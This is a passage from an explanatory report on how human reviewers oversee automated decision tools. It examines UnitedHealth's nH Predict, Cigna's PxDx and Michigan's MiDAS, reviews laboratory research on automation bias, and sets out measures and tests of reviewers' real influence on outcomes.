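UnitedHealth Group describes nH Predict in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the filing, the tool estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. It also estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much therapy and help at home she will need, and whether she is likely to return to hospital. None of these outputs is a coverage decision, so nH Predict performs analysis.

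Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, then review each stay at intervals. They can extend coverage but not end it. A coordinator who can't establish that more care is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director, a physician who makes the decision. naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and 122 medical directors. The company maintains that the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient's clinical information and never rely on nH Predict to deny care. By the company's account, decision selection is at level 1, where the computer offers no help.

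According to the same filing, coordinators also use the prediction to help set the dates of their reviews, although they have the final say over the schedule. Suppose a patient needs 30 days of care, and each review has a 5% chance of wrongly ending her coverage. One review before day 30 puts her at a 5% risk, while four put her at a risk of about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). The prediction could therefore affect her coverage by changing how many reviews she has, even if no physician ever saw it. Some reviews would take place anyway because Medicare's rules require periodic assessments, but the map still needs a row for scheduling.

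### The reported target

Journalists at STAT, a health news outlet, described a much more direct influence. According to their summary on the Online Journalism Awards page *Denied by AI*, naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection, and employees who did not follow the predictions faced dismissal. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) adds that the target was previously 3%, and that the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time.

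A 1% margin is very small for a stay of a few weeks. STAT's *Denied by AI* (2023) describes an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder whose stay was predicted by an algorithm to last 16.6 days. A 3% margin on that stay would be about 12 hours, and a 1% margin about four hours. An overall target lets long stays offset short ones, but a coordinator who allowed one such patient five extra days would use up the 1% margin for 30 patients.

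KFF Health News reports that Security Health Plan of Wisconsin, a different insurer from UnitedHealth, wanted to end Ken Drost's coverage after 16 days, the number that naviHealth had predicted. Drost, who was 87 and recovering from hip surgery, still needed help to get out of bed. He stayed another week at a cost of $2,624 and lost two appeals. The insurer agreed to pay just before the hearing on his third. This one case cannot show that the prediction determined the date.

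### The lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of the company in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

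His estate and another family sued in November 2023. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* reports that they alleged the company knowingly used a model with a 90% error rate to override patients' doctors. A naviHealth spokesperson replied that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

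The 90% figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, so the error rate for all denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to nearly 100%. A reversal also shows an error in the coverage decision, which may not have come from an error in the predicted number of days.

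*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. naviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. But UnitedHealth says that coordinators have not used nH Predict for admission requests since May 2023. If that is true, naviHealth's denials had a high reversal rate even without the tool, so an investigator also has to examine the criteria, training and incentives behind them.

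The same caution applies to the rise in denials after naviHealth took over the work, which cannot be attributed to the software's predictions alone because naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. Citing a Senate investigation, Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* reports that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The insurer objected that the Senate report mischaracterised its clinical practices.

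No court has yet decided what role the tool played. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He kept two contract claims, which depend on whether UnitedHealth honoured its statement that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge required the company to hand over documents about the tool's design, including whether the designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid coordinators and medical directors, but does not have to disclose the tool's source code.

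Unlike the code, the evidence on pay and evaluation could show whether staff were free to disagree with a prediction. That evidence will take time to reach a trial, because *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. In August 2026, the parties were still disputing a late defence against the claim that customers had overpaid for their insurance, according to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

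### Why reviewers follow an output

If STAT's account is right, staff at naviHealth followed the predictions, but that alone does not explain why. A reviewer might follow an output for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

The person who signs may have no independent information. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who checks a bibliography without looking anything up, when an invented reference can look exactly like a real one. They report that, in early 2026, roughly one in 277 biomedical papers cited a nonexistent work. A caseworker who sees only a risk score likewise has nothing to check it against. This explanation fits naviHealth less well, because coordinators collect documents from the facility and medical directors review clinical information.

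A high rate of agreement with the software is not proof of automation bias, because even a reviewer with her own information may be right to follow it. Suppose a benefits model correctly classifies 90% of claims as accurate or inaccurate, a caseworker working alone correctly classifies 70%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 claims, they will disagree on about 340. The model will be right about 270 of these and the caseworker about 70, so she would make fewer mistakes by following the model. If better evidence raises her accuracy to 95%, they will disagree on about 140 claims, and she will be right about 95 of them.

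A reviewer who has the documents may also agree with the automated analysis because there isn't time to read them. A physician who reviews 20 cases in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each, while one who reviews 100 has less than five. UnitedHealth's filing gives the number of medical directors but not their caseloads, so it neither supports nor rules out this explanation.

Some offices make disagreement more work than agreement, as the Home Office did when it required reasons only for rejecting IPIC's recommendations. naviHealth's formal procedure makes disagreement easier. A coordinator can extend a stay alone but has to involve a physician to end it, so coordinators taking the easier option would probably extend stays. The reported target would counteract this by making each extra day a problem for the coordinator.

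Targets have the strongest reported evidence in this case. They can also make a prediction look more accurate than it is. If a patient needs 22 days, but the tool predicts 17 and the insurer stops paying on day 17, her file may record a 17-day stay that matches the prediction. A model retrained on such files would predict 17 days for the next similar patient, even if he also needed 22.

A fixed rule can link an analysis to an action and leave the reviewer nothing to choose. Amsterdam's cut-off for investigations worked this way, but UnitedHealth describes no such rule for nH Predict. However, STAT reported that the company used secret rules to keep some patients, including people with cognitive impairment, from getting rehabilitation at all. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted that naviHealth refused nursing home residents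 admission to skilled nursing more than three times as often as it refused other enrollees. A rule could produce that pattern, but so could differences in patients' needs or in how reviewers understood the criteria.

Automation bias can occur without any of these pressures. It could explain why physicians reportedly deferred to the algorithm, but they might also have been responding to the target. Several causes can operate together, and an office can test for each with closed files or randomly chosen teams.

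| Possible cause | What the office changes or checks | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| No independent information | Gives reviewers the source documents | Reviewers reject more wrong outputs |
| Too little time | Reduces caseloads | Reviewers reject more wrong outputs |
| Extra work to disagree | Requires a reason for every choice | Reviewers disagree more often |
| Target for agreement | Drops the target for some teams | Those teams depart further from the predictions |
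| Fixed rule | Checks the manual and the software's settings | Reviewers have only one permitted choice |
| Automation bias | Has reviewers judge each case before seeing the output | Reviewers catch errors they would otherwise miss |

### Laboratory evidence

Most laboratory research on stages compares automation that helps with analysis with automation that helps with decisions. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury compared status information, which describes a situation, with recommendations, which name an action. Wrong recommendations hurt people's performance more than wrong status information did. Someone with wrong status information still has to choose what to do, and may notice a problem while choosing.

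Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation, which is higher when software covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage. They also ranked the results, counting only statistically significant differences because few experiments reported effect sizes. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for the same order.

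| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped while it worked, but left people less able to take over when it stopped. Both effects were stronger in six experiments that compared automation on either side of the boundary between analysis and action selection, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people are most vulnerable once software begins choosing the action. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where it matters that they can take over.

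The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Crocoll and Coury's was not one of them. The boundary is plausible and agrees with their result, but it rests on less evidence than a count of 18 experiments suggests.

One of the 18 experiments, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), tested 30 people on a simulated control task with occasional failures. When software chose among the options, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness, though performance improved only slightly. People recovered less well from failures when software carried out the actions. The boundary would suggest that automating the choice causes this harm, but in that task automating implementation did.

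### Why the office can differ from the laboratory

These experiments suggest that automating analysis is safer than automating decisions, yet nH Predict, an analysis tool, reportedly determined how long patients stayed. Both can be true if "safer" means only that people cope better with a faulty analysis than with a faulty recommendation. A faulty analysis can still do harm when staff follow it.

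The meta-analysis's breakdown figures come from experiments in which the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand. In an office, the most important failure is wrong advice from a system that is still running. nH Predict, for example, could harm a patient by continuing to produce a number that was too low. The meta-analysis counted failures to notice wrong advice under situation awareness, which had a weaker relationship with automation.

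Another explanation is that laboratory operators could still see the raw data and act on it. Seeing the data and being able to act on it are two conditions that can fail separately. The Dutch reviewers of childcare benefit could act on the applications in front of them, but never saw the ones that the model had passed over. At naviHealth, coordinators and physicians had clinical information, but if STAT's account is right, this was not enough to protect patients. The coordinators could not act on what they saw without missing a target.

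Onnasch and colleagues offered a related explanation, that people who choose an action themselves stay more aware of the situation. A coordinator under the reported target would still formally choose between clicking "extend" and referring the case to a physician. But if only one choice is safe for her job, she has little reason to weigh the patient's condition, and choosing might no longer keep her aware of the situation.

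None of the laboratory results isolates the effect of access to raw data or the freedom to act. Onnasch and colleagues checked whether the effects depended on how a system displayed its automated process and found no relationship, but they had too few experiments to rule one out. The imaginary benefits office could test both conditions on closed files. It would give half of its caseworkers the full file and half only the score, then tell half of each group that managers will reward agreement with the software. If caseworkers with full files catch planted errors only when there is no reward for agreement, both conditions matter.

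### Do the laboratory results apply to professionals?

Jamieson and Skraaning object that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex work. Only four of its 18 experiments used people other than students, and one of those tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. In these four experiments, more automation improved routine performance among airline pilots, worsened it among the military personnel and made no significant difference in the other two groups. Only one of the four groups, air traffic controllers, was tested after a breakdown, and the degree of automation made no significant difference to their performance then.

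Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator. Automating more of the operators' procedures had no significant effect on routine performance or workload, and situation awareness rose instead of falling. They argued that finer distinctions between levels would not fix the predictions, because the underlying concepts were probably wrong.

Onnasch and colleagues partly addressed this in their meta-analysis. They found no difference between experts and other participants, although with only three experiments on experts they could easily have missed one. A tau of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because under their method it means only that an experiment found no significant difference. Kaber defended the levels as handy and said that designers have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the lack of a replacement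 does not make a poor prediction useful.

Their objection rules out predicting a caseworker's errors from a stage profile alone, but it does not show that professionals are immune to automated advice. A benefits office also differs from a nuclear control room, where operators can see how the plant responds to what they do. A caseworker who wrongly stops a payment may never learn of the mistake unless the claimant appeals.

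Professionals do reject automated advice. In the Utah bail trial, judges who saw a recommendation to release someone without cash bail rejected it in about 72% of cases, even though they had only paper files to work from. But the rejections cannot show whether the judges were correcting the tool's errors or applying a harsher standard of their own.

Appeals also show that insurers' staff can reach a different answer when somebody challenges the first one. Across the 19 insurers in the inspector general's review, patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials for skilled nursing admission, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. By December 2022, according to Fierce Healthcare, UnitedHealthcare had a working group on using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and win. An insurer could use such predictions to correct doubtful denials before issuing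 them, or to correct only those that patients were likely to appeal.

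## Measuring how much the reviewer changes

The override rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the machine's output, is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Suppose two caseworkers in the imaginary benefits office each review 1,000 claims and reject 20 of the software's suggestions, an override rate of 2%. The first reads every file before looking at the suggestion. She disagrees with the software about 30 claims, then changes her mind about 10 of them. The second sees the suggestion first. He would have disagreed about 300 claims if he had worked alone, but he accepts the suggestion for 280 of them. Their override logs look the same, even though she reached nearly the same conclusions as the software independently and he deferred to it. Li and colleagues showed, for monitors of AI systems, that further analysis of identical records can't distinguish such cases,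 so the office needs other evidence.

A high override rate is ambiguous too, because a reviewer can reject sound suggestions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends checking the reasons for rejections, the time spent on reviews, and individual cases as well as the rate. Similarly, according to Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs.

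### Entropy and the reviewer's share

Douer and Meyer built a more refined measure on the four stages. In their model, the machine and the person can each perform the first three stages, and the system then carries out a single action. They define human responsibility as the share of the unpredictability in those final actions that remains even if you know everything the machine produced. By responsibility they mean causal contribution, not blame or the duties in a job description.

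Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. If an office denies half of its claims, the outcome of the next one is as hard to guess as a coin toss, and the entropy is 1 bit. If the office denies every claim, there is nothing to guess and the entropy is 0. When the office denies a share p of claims and approves the rest, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An office that denies 2% of claims has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, because anyone who guesses "approved" will nearly always be right. The responsibility measure is a ratio of two entropies:

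Responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome and Y is the machine's outputs. H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome, and H(Z | Y) is the average entropy that remains once Y is known. The ratio H(Z | Y) / H(Z) is 0 if the machine's outputs determine the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of them.

Suppose the software marks 400 of 1,000 files "deny" and 600 "approve", and the reviewer follows 98% of the marks in each group. She denies 392 files from the first group and 12 from the second, a total of 404, so H(Z) is 0.973 bits. Within each group, her decision differs from the mark 2% of the time, so H(Z | Y) is 0.141 bits. Her responsibility is 0.141/0.973, or about 0.15. If she follows only 80% of the marks in each group, she denies 320 + 120 = 440 files. H(Z) is then 0.990 bits, H(Z | Y) is 0.722 bits, and her responsibility is about 0.73.

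When the override rate is low, the measure rises much faster than the override rate does. A reviewer with a value of 0.15 changed 2% of the outcomes, not 15%, so a manager who reports the value should also report the override rate.

Y must include every output that the reviewer saw. Suppose she approves all files marked "deny" whose scores are barely above the threshold, and follows every other mark. If Y includes only the marks, she seems to contribute something. Once Y also includes the scores, her decisions are predictable and the value falls to 0. The value is also 0 if every file has a different score, whatever the reviewer does, because each score occurs only once and leaves no variation to measure. An investigator should therefore group the scores into bands with many files in each.

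### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and a person who decides whether to engage them. They described each by its sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of object apart. Sensitivity is the distance between the average readings for the two kinds, measured in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, a sensitivity of 1 means classifying about 69% of each kind correctly, and 2.3 means about 87%.

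The person's share falls as the machine's sensitivity rises relative to hers. It drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and approaches zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. If she is three times as sensitive as the machine, her share is close to 100%. If the two are equally sensitive, her share is 60–80% when both are poor, because the machine's advice helps her little, and 40–60% when both are accurate.

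These figures assume that the person and the machine weigh errors in the same way. If they don't, the person has reason to disregard even accurate advice. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the person, her share is below 10% if their decision criteria are similar, but 40–50% if the criteria differ more than tenfold. The same effect could occur at the benefits office if a supplier set the software to catch nearly every error and the caseworkers cared more about avoiding needless suspensions.

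The model gives the same share to a person who must authorise each action (level 5 on the 1978 scale) and to one who can only veto it (level 6). That result depends on ignoring time. In practice, a caseworker who is busy at five o'clock may lose her chance to veto a suspension.

The mix of cases, the software and the reviewer's habits must also stay stable during the period measured. The predictions assume an ideally rational user who knows how accurate the machine is and combines its advice with her own information in the best possible way. They also assume that her information comes from a different source, such as a camera image alongside a radar signal. A caseworker often reads the same pay records that the model has already used, so she probably has less to add than these figures suggest. An office can calculate the ratio from its own records without assuming rationality or separate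 sources, provided that the period was stable.

### Experiments with people

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the predictions with the behaviour of 60 students. The students played quality inspectors and judged whether each rectangle came from a group that was longer on average ("defective") or shorter ("intact"). A red or green indicator showed how a classification system had classified the rectangle. The experimenters set the difficulty of the judgement and the accuracy of the system. They analysed only the last 50 of the 100 trials with each system, after the students had learned the task.

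| Accuracy possible alone | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The predictions put the four combinations in the right order, but were far off when a weak inspector had a strong system. Those students overestimated their own ability and relied too little on the indicator. Their combined performance was equivalent to an accuracy of about 84%, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the system, which was right 87% of the time.

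A second experiment with 30 students repeated that combination and found a share of 43%, again far above the predicted 12%. The same students also used a system that was just as sensitive but designed to miss almost no defects. It flagged about 80% of items, and only about half of those were defective. With this system, the predicted share rose to 73% and the measured share to 85%, which supports the claim that people contribute more when a machine weighs errors differently.

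The weak inspectors' mistake was the opposite of automation bias. They had a simple task, feedback after every answer and no manager who rewarded agreement, so the result is a poor guide to how much caseworkers defer. It does show that a reviewer can have a large influence on the outcome and make it worse.

### Why a larger share can mean worse decisions

Suppose the software's marks are wrong in 80 of the 400 "deny" files and 120 of the 600 "approve" files. One reviewer overrides those 200 marks and leaves no errors. Another overrides 20% of each group at random, without opening a file. On average he corrects 40 errors and creates 160 new ones, which leaves 320 errors. Both reviewers have a responsibility of 0.73. A third reviewer who reversed every mark would score 0, because anyone who knew the marks could predict all his decisions.

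The measure also does not separate deference from independent agreement. The two caseworkers with an override rate of 2% would get the same low value if their overrides fell in the same groups. Douer and Meyer measure the person's *unique* contribution, which excludes any conclusion the machine had also reached, however carefully the person reached it.

An overall value can also hide the fact that one group gets no real review. In ICO guidance on hiring, a manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and responses, while another candidate may be rejected with a click because of a low score. Suppose the benefits reviewer follows all 400 "deny" marks and 80% of the 600 "approve" marks. Her overall responsibility is 0.43, but she changes nothing for the people the software marked for denial. The office should therefore report a separate override rate for each kind of output.

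Someone who disputes a single decision can't use the ratio, because one outcome has no measurable entropy. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) proposed two measures for single decisions. The first compares three estimates of the facts: one from the machine's information, one from the reviewer's own information and one from both. The reviewer's share is small if the combined estimate is close to the machine's. The second compares the expected value of the reviewer's action with that of the best action available. The first measure assumes that the reviewer combined the information perfectly, so it describes what a careful reviewer would have learned from the file, even if the actual reviewer never opened it.

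### Tests of the reviewer

Written procedures can show that an office has arranged for oversight. A checklist from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) helps EU institutions assess the maturity of their arrangements, but it is not meant as a formal compliance test. To learn what reviewers change, the office has to vary what they see or check their decisions against better evidence. These tests cover only claims that reach a reviewer, so the office still needs random samples of those that don't.

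One method is to have the caseworker read the file and enter an outcome before the screen shows the suggestion, then make her final decision. The office can count how often her first outcome matched the suggestion, how often she switched and whether switching made her more accurate. This would distinguish the two caseworkers with the 2% override rate. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that to assess a system effectively, a person must be able to judge at least partly independently of it. The method requires a full reading of every file tested, which may use up the time the software was meant to save. It also changes the behaviour it measures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it as a remedy for deference, so the results may make ordinary reviews look more independent than they are.

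An office can **withhold the output at random** from some files and compare the decisions with those on files that include it. In the Dane County bail trial, which used this method, the judge usually agreed with the recommendation even without seeing it. Looking only at the cases where the judge saw the recommendation would therefore have given the software too much credit for the agreement. Live trials can be fair when nobody knows whether the tool helps, but if it does, some claimants go without its benefits. Detecting small effects also takes many cases. An office would need about 850 files in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 76%.

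Comparing decisions with and without AI can also show how many errors the AI caused. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, both with and without AI assistance. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of errors, not of all diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether the clinicians made more errors with the AI than without it.

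**Inserting known errors.** The office gives reviewers suggestions it knows are wrong and counts how many they reject. ICO's *Human review* suggests a form of this, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. The test directly measures whether reviewers catch bad advice, but only for the kinds of error the office thought to insert. If the inserted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the reviewers will look better than they are. The office must also stop the test decisions before they affect a claimant.

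**Checking the accuracy of overrides.** Experienced staff re-examine a sample of files without knowing what the software or the reviewer decided. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes risks from human intervention among those that oversight should reduce, and this check can reveal them. Suppose the software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 files and a caseworker overrides 20 suggestions, 15 of them correctly. Her overrides are 75% accurate, but she has caught only 15% of the errors and added 5 of her own, so the total falls from 100 to 90. An office that re-examined only the overrides would find the 75% accuracy but miss the 85 errors among the 980 suggestions she accepted. A random sample of 200 accepted suggestions would contain about 17 of them. The check mainly requires expert time, and for some decisions even experts may not agree on the right answer.

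The time a caseworker spends on each file takes little work to measure, because software in many offices already records it. A caseworker who approves a 40-page file in 20 seconds can't have read it, but having it open for 20 minutes doesn't prove that she did, because she may have been on the phone. The log is more informative if it also shows which documents she opened and whether she spends longer on complicated files. If managers turn the average time into a target, staff can meet it by leaving files open.

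If the office assigns files at random, large differences in override rates between caseworkers mean that a claimant's outcome depends on who opens her file. Small differences may be due to chance. A caseworker with a true override rate of 2% will usually make between 4 and 16 overrides in 500 files, so a colleague with three times as many is not necessarily more sceptical. This comparison needs no extra reviews, but it can't show which caseworker is right, and caseworkers who all defer to the system equally will look consistent.

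### A small test with wrong suggestions

Suppose the office wants to know whether wrong suggestions mislead its ten caseworkers. Two senior colleagues choose 160 closed files and agree on the correct outcome of each without seeing the software's output. The office randomly selects 80 of the files to carry a wrong suggestion and leaves the other 80 without one. It needs the second group for comparison because a caseworker may decide a file wrongly simply because the file is difficult.

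The number of files comes from a standard formula for comparing two proportions, where n is the number in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. If the office expects caseworkers to decide 80% of files correctly without a suggestion and wants to detect a fall to 60% with a wrong suggestion, n is 7.84 × 0.40/0.04, or 79 after rounding up. Using 80 gives each caseworker eight files of each kind. To detect a fall to 70%, the office would need about 290 files in each group.

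The office tells staff that a test will take place, but not which files belong to it. Over several weeks, it mixes each caseworker's 16 test files with at least 64 live claims, so that planted errors make up no more than a tenth of the work. It updates the dates on the closed files and never gives a caseworker a file they originally handled. At 15 minutes a file, the test takes 40 hours of caseworkers' time, plus the senior colleagues' time.

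If caseworkers decide 64 of 80 files correctly without a suggestion and 48 of 80 with a wrong one, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 34. The office can conclude that wrong suggestions mislead its staff, though not precisely how often. If caseworkers decide 60% of the files correctly in both groups, deference is a less likely explanation than difficult files or poor training. Eight planted errors per person are too few to rank individual caseworkers. The formula also assumes that these ten caseworkers are the whole staff, so an office with hundreds would have to test more people as well as more files.

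A fall of 20 points would not by itself justify removing the suggestions. Adding a third group of 80 files with correct suggestions would show how much those suggestions help. If they raised accuracy from 80% to 95%, and the software were right nine times out of ten, caseworkers would decide about 92% of claims correctly with the software, compared with 80% without it.

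## Following the decision into automatic denials and notices

After someone chooses an outcome, the office still has to carry it out, and this step is the last chance to stop a mistake. In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers who automate much of the decision to keep a deliberate human act in action implementation. A person who has to act to put a decision into effect may notice that it is wrong, which is known as error trapping.

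Studies have examined pilots who receive instructions from air traffic control as text. A pilot can load an instruction into the aircraft's computer with a single "accept" button or enter the values by hand. More errors got through when pilots used the button. A pilot has to read a new altitude to type it in, but can press the button without reading it.

### Letters, batches and silence

Pre-filled letters can have the same effect in the imaginary benefits office. A caseworker who has to write in the number of hours from the March pay slip must open the slip, and may see that the software misread it. When the software has already filled in the number, she can send the letter without checking the slip.

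Batch approval weakens the check further. Suppose the screen presents suggested denials in groups of 50, and 2% of all suggested denials are wrong. About 64% of the groups (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) will contain at least one wrong denial, and the caseworker ought to stop each of those groups. But she can approve all 50 denials with one click, and the screen doesn't show which files need checking.

Some offices send denials automatically unless somebody objects, which is level 6 on the 1978 scale. No one has to act for a denial to go out, so if the caseworker is ill on Tuesday, every denial due that day is still sent.

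Manual entry also takes time, and people make typing errors. The cockpit result may not apply well to offices, because a pilot types the value that might be wrong, while a caseworker can paste a standard paragraph without thinking about the claimant. The manual step should therefore require the caseworker to consult the evidence. For example, the software could leave the number of hours blank and hold the letter if the caseworker's entry differs from its own figure. The office could require this only for denials to avoid delaying approvals.

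### Calculating the time for each file

An investigator can check whether reviewers had time to read the files by using three numbers that most offices already have:

Seconds per file = reviewers × hours each × 3,600 / number of denials

Suppose ten reviewers share 90,000 denials and each has 120 hours to review them. Together they have 1,200 hours, or 48 seconds per file. If a proper reading takes ten minutes, they can read 7,200 files, or 8% of the total. Giving every file a proper reading would take 125 reviewers.

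The average can hide an uneven division of time. If the reviewers spend ten minutes on each of 4,500 difficult files, they have about 19 seconds for each of the others. The result is also an upper limit, since it assumes they never take breaks or attend meetings.

### Cigna's PxDx reviews

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". When a doctor bills for a test, software compares the code for the test with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the codes match under Cigna's coverage policies, the software pays the claim. If they don't, a company medical director has to sign the denial.

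ProPublica, which examined internal records with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds. Former employees said that the doctors did not see patient records.

Cigna called the story distorted and said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the review happens after treatment, and that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It described the software as simple sorting technology that uses no algorithms or artificial intelligence. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides in a later lawsuit, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said that directors review the procedure, the diagnosis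 code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

The time test can be applied without the disputed average. According to ProPublica, one director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had spent eight hours on each of the 41 weekdays doing nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

Ten seconds may be enough to compare two codes, but the software has already done that, so a director who only repeats the comparison adds little. Ten seconds is far too short to judge whether a particular patient needed the test. Cigna's account of what directors see fits comparing codes better than judging a patient's need.

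As reported, acquisition and analysis are automatic, and so is action implementation once a director signs. Decision selection is at level 7 or higher for claims the software pays. For the others, it is formally at level 4, because a director can reject the proposed denial. Cigna makes much of the real choice earlier, when it decides which diagnoses justify each test.

In 2014, for example, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Until then it had paid for every such test without looking at the file. Officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 additional denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had often been cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. Bulk signatures removed most of that cost. Automating the last stage therefore made it worthwhile to deny claims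 that had been cheaper to pay, and Cigna added the test.

Cigna denied one patient, Nick van Terheyden, coverage for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. The judge held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with that promise. At this stage he had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so the order doesn't establish how the directors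 actually worked.

The same order shows why notices matter. A Cigna medical officer testified in writing that patients receive a separate letter after every PxDx denial. Three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter and offered no evidence that Cigna had used PxDx on their claims, so the judge dismissed their complaints about the process. A letter that identifies the process lets a patient or a court tell which process the insurer used on a claim.

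The case is still far from a verdict. Two named plaintiffs remained in August 2026, and both sides proposed 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs to request class-action status (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026).

### Michigan's MiDAS

With PxDx, a doctor still signed each denial. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency went further and used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud without any employee making the finding. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and, when they differed, sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If no answer arrived by the deadline, the software could record a finding of fraud, issue the notice and start collecting the money, with a penalty that could be several times the original sum.

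For people who didn't reply, all four stages were automatic, with decision selection at level 8 or higher. Only the accused person could veto the decision, and they might not know about it.

Silence is poor evidence of guilt if innocent people are as likely to miss the message as guilty ones. Suppose the software finds 1,000 discrepancies, of which 900 have an innocent explanation, such as an employer's late report. If 70% of each group never see the questionnaire, the software records 700 findings of fraud, of which 630 are wrong. That error rate of 90% is the same as if the agency had accused everyone with a discrepancy without sending a questionnaire.

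The agency later reviewed its cases and found that most of the fraud findings made by software alone were wrong. Many of the findings made with staff involvement were also wrong, so involving staff in every case would not have been enough without better evidence. Michigan stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and later settled a class action by claimants.

### Australia's Robodebt

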